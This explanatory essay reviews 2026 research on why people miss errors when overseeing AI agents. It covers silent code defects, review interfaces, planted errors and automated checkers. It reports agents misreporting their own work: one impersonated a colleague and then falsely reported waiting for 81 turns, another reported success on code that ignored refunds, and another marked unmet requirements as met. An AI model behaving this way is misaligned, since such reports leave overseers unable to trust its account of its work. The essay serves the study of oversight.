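A run of successes makes people check less. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. One checked the system's work at first, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result. Checking less isn't necessarily a mistake, and the same is true of drivers who look up less often.

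The start of a failure also looks normal, as it does with cruise control. Readers expect a fluent, well-organised answer, and a wrong answer is usually as fluent as a right one, so it can keep looking normal however long someone reads it.

### What does not carry over

A driver who keeps watching gets better evidence every second, because the image of the car ahead keeps growing. A wrong figure in a report looks the same however many times it is reread, so the reviewer has to seek out more evidence, for example by running tests or looking up sources, and needs some reason to do so.

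Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Typically, the error entered 18% of the way through the run and showed only after a further 67% of the run had passed. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An AI model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so these figures don't show how often such evidence would lead a reviewer to a real error.

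Evidence that an agent has failed may grow little as the failure continues. In one documented run at a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, and the eightieth report would have looked much like the first.

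Reviewers also usually work at their own pace, so response time, the main measure in the driving studies, matters less than whether they find the error before anyone uses the work. Supervising an agent that can delete files or make payments while it runs is more like supervising an automated car, because a supervisor who responds late may be unable to undo the damage.

The biggest difference between drivers and people using an AI assistant is how much they can predict. Drivers know roughly what the road should look like, with or without cruise control, but people often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer. Suppose someone asks how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and thinks every whole number of dollars from 1 to 200 is equally likely. Any answer in that range has a surprise of 7.6 bits, whether right or wrong, so surprise can't help this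 person spot an error in that range.

### The same defect with and without an error message

In one of the programming tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set, a coding agent has to write a function that adds up a customer's charges and subtracts any refunds, but its code ignores the refunds. Suppose the agent reports success and all the supplied tests pass because none includes a refund. The passing tests reassure the reviewer much as silence from a good alarm reassures a driver, even though they don't cover the broken part.

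If 3% of accounts have a refund, a reviewer who inspects 20 random accounts has a 54% chance of seeing no wrong balance, and studying the same 20 for longer doesn't help. One deliberate test would show the error, since an account with a £40 charge and a £40 refund should have a balance of zero and this code gives £40. But £40 is an ordinary balance, so a reviewer who hasn't worked out that the answer should be zero could run that test and still miss the error.

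Suppose one of the supplied tests does include a refund. The agent can't get it to pass, and stops with a message that the result should have been 0 but was 40. The reviewer then knows that something is wrong, roughly where it is, and what the right answer would have been. This is equivalent to an alerted handover, and the reviewer faces a similar problem to the driver's, because repairing the function means understanding code that somebody else wrote. But the reviewer has time to do that, unlike the driver of a car at 100 km/h. When the failure is silent, nobody starts on the repair, and the company may overcharge customers for months.

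### What people miss when they review an agent's work

Three studies from 2026 looked at how people oversee agents. None tested predictive processing, so they can show where review fails but not whether a missing prediction error causes the failure.

In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which the supplied checks did not catch. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed to the problem. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

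People resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result (39%). Their confidence was only slightly lower for the defects they didn't resolve, averaging 4.12 on a five-point scale in the first round of tasks, compared with 4.30 for the ones they did. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar gap between people's confidence in verifying AI answers and their ability to spot wrong ones, which persisted over three waves of testing.

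In 65 of the 71 cases, people made some effort beyond running the required checks. The table shows how the 43 failures happened.

| What the person did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
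| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats oversight as a signal detection task, distinguishes overseers' access to the relevant cues from whether they notice them and how they interpret them. Drivers on the test track had the obstacle in plain view and mostly seem to have misinterpreted it. Only five of the programmers' failures clearly fit that description. In most of the others, the programmer never ran a test that would have exposed the defect. Looking and understanding are harder to separate in code review than in driving, because a reviewer has to understand what could go wrong before knowing what to look at. The faulty line was in the editor the whole time, and eye tracking did not reliably predict who would catch it.

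Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they must have spent some of the extra time fixing it.

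A visible failure may make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the overall rate of catching silent defects was about the same before and after a visible failure. Drivers in the simulator study still braked sooner at the second cruise control failure after two normal braking events, but the samples are too small to conclude that the effect fades faster for programmers.

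*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent's standard interface lists every step, with screenshots. In the first study, people found this record long and repetitive. On one task, the aquarium question, 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

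In the second study, researchers replaced the long record with one of three summaries and asked people to judge finished answers. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". This fits the predictive account if readers compare the agent's steps with what they would have done themselves, but the researchers didn't measure those expectations.

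In the third study, the researchers compared the standard interface with a new one that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. Twelve people each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The new interface cut the average time to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. Accuracy barely changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct using the new interface and 35 using the standard one. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the standard one. The researchers suspect that confidence rose because of the green ticks beside the requirements, which appeared even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence in wrong answers is a reason for caution.

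Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use software agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. They put their effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan with the agent beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards. They gave agents fairly small tasks, which may be why watching seemed unnecessary.

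Many of them took shortcuts in the review. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed. Some also trusted the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know. Reviewers have the least basis for predicting the right result in that situation, so errors there should be especially hard to notice. But one developer of serious software said, "I read every single line."

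### Remedies and how well researchers have tested them

Each view of the driver's delay suggests something a reviewer could do. Few of these remedies have good evidence from people who use AI.

| Remedy | Where it comes from | Evidence from people reviewing AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the result before reading it | Prediction-error view | Tested on decisions with AI advice, not on agents' longer work |
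| Check more when more is at stake | Expectancy view | Tested on decisions with AI advice, where people weighed the cost of checking against the stakes |
| Plant known errors | Expectancy view | Inferred, mainly from visual search |
| Make the evidence easier to find | Accumulation view | Tested, with mixed results |
| Have the system flag its uncertainty | Graded warnings in cars | Related evidence only, and discouraging |

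The aquarium visitor who thought 200 answers equally likely could make a rough calculation before seeing the AI's answer. If this narrows the saving to a 20-dollar range with 95% confidence, an answer inside the range has a surprise of 4.4 bits and an answer outside it 11.8 bits, so a large error now stands out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar technique, cognitive forcing, in which people must make their own prediction before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI advice.

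A reviewer of an agent's work could write down the expected balance before running the refund test. That would help people like the five who produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise it, though it wouldn't help a reviewer who never thought to test a refund.

*Checking by stakes.* Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a mathematical model to work out how long a reviewer should check. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average if there is one, 10 minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking then pays only if the chance of an error is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that level, the best checking time in minutes is

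checking time = 5 × ln(chance of an error / 0.0085)

This comes to about 12 minutes of checking for work that is wrong 10% of the time, and less than a minute for work that is wrong 1% of the time. If a missed error did ten times as much harm, the second kind of work would also call for about 12 minutes. The calculation for drivers' glances gave an all-or-nothing answer, but here the checking time changes gradually because each extra minute finds fewer errors.

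In the model, a sensible reviewer always stops checking when the chance of a remaining error falls to about 0.85%. A better AI therefore reduces checking time, but just as many errors get through until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that compared draft briefs with company filings. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It also tended to check everything or nothing, which the formula doesn't predict. The result isn't direct evidence about people.

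People already seem to weigh the effort of checking AI advice against what is at stake, as they did in a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues that Lijo cites. But reviewers don't know the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 pieces of its work and find no errors.

If 1% of an agent's changes contain a real defect and the employer plants defects in another 5%, reviewers encounter defects six times as often. This should counteract the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers also get feedback when they miss a planted defect, which they seldom get when they miss a real one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors but warn that employers could use the results to monitor and judge their staff.

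The programming experiment came close to testing this, because participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks seem to have addressed the task's requirements. Every participant got the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

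Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look for the wrong thing. Realistic errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in research papers. The first version was too easy for AI reviewers, and making it harder meant deleting necessary information from the papers as well as inserting mistakes.

The requirements interface was meant to make evidence easier to find, and it made people faster and more confident without clearly making them more accurate. Listing sources may work better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a 2025 question-answering study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the assistant listed its sources. In the aquarium studies, though, some people accepted a wrong answer because there was evidence beside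 it, so evidence seems to help only if people examine it.

*Flagging uncertainty.* *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so its low confidence helped identify questions that needed a person. But when the model was wrong, people who saw its outputs adopted its answer more than half the time. It may therefore be better to withhold the model's answer to a flagged question until the person has given their own, though none of these studies tested this.

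AI systems sometimes make errors without any uncertainty they could flag. *Code-MUE* (2026) describes programming tasks on which a model's uncertainty was close to zero but its solutions were wrong. In one, a small coding model misinterpreted "even digits" and repeatedly produced the same wrong solution. The steering system that follows the wrong road marking is similar, because it also detects no error.

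### Is human review the wrong place to put the burden?

Almost all of these remedies require more work from the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users already carry nearly the whole burden. AI companies tell them to double-check the output but give them little help. An agent also produces text faster than anyone can read it, and asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. The developers who use agents similarly complained that after every correction they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

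Using the tool may also weaken the reviewer's own skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such a growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

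One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This reply is good for agents but weaker for assistants that only answer questions, because a reader can evaluate an answer much as they would a search result.

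An alternative is to let machines do more of the checking. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test in which the pipeline's checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. Most would have got through without one review stage, called the co-lead. The pipeline's rate is far higher than the programmers' 28 out of 71, but the two aren't directly comparable because the defects and tasks were different.

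Automated checkers are most useful together if they make different mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same errors. Asking an agent to check its own code, as some of the programmers did, is probably closer to the second case. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different language models caught surprisingly different errors, which is a good reason to combine them.

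Automated checks can also fail silently. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes monitors that confirmed the intermediate steps of a backup but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running and nothing reported a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks dropped out of the total. The person in charge tested some of the checks by deliberately recreating failures and confirming that the checks caught them. These tests are useful, but someone has to keep repeating them, and a long series of passes gives that person less and less reason to do so.

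A very good checker may also leave staff unable to do its job when it fails. Gan and Gan simulate organisations that decide how much to spend on keeping their staff in practice. The simulated organisation with the best automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first breaks down, because its staff no longer practise. The one with the weakest checker detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75% when it first breaks down.

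On balance, the routine search for errors is better left to independent automated checks, because a reviewer with no idea of the right answer adds little by rereading the work. People would instead test those checks and approve actions that can't be undone. Victor and colleagues reached a similar view about automation that relies on drivers.

People still have to decide what counts as right. Three of the aquarium participants noticed that ticket prices changed from day to day. They wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or the weekend price, and no automated check could have chosen between them. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed was willing to stop reading an agent's code altogether, as long as humans took full responsibility for the tests. In the billing example, a person would have to specify that a full refund brings the balance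 to zero. An automated test could then check every later version of the code against that prediction.
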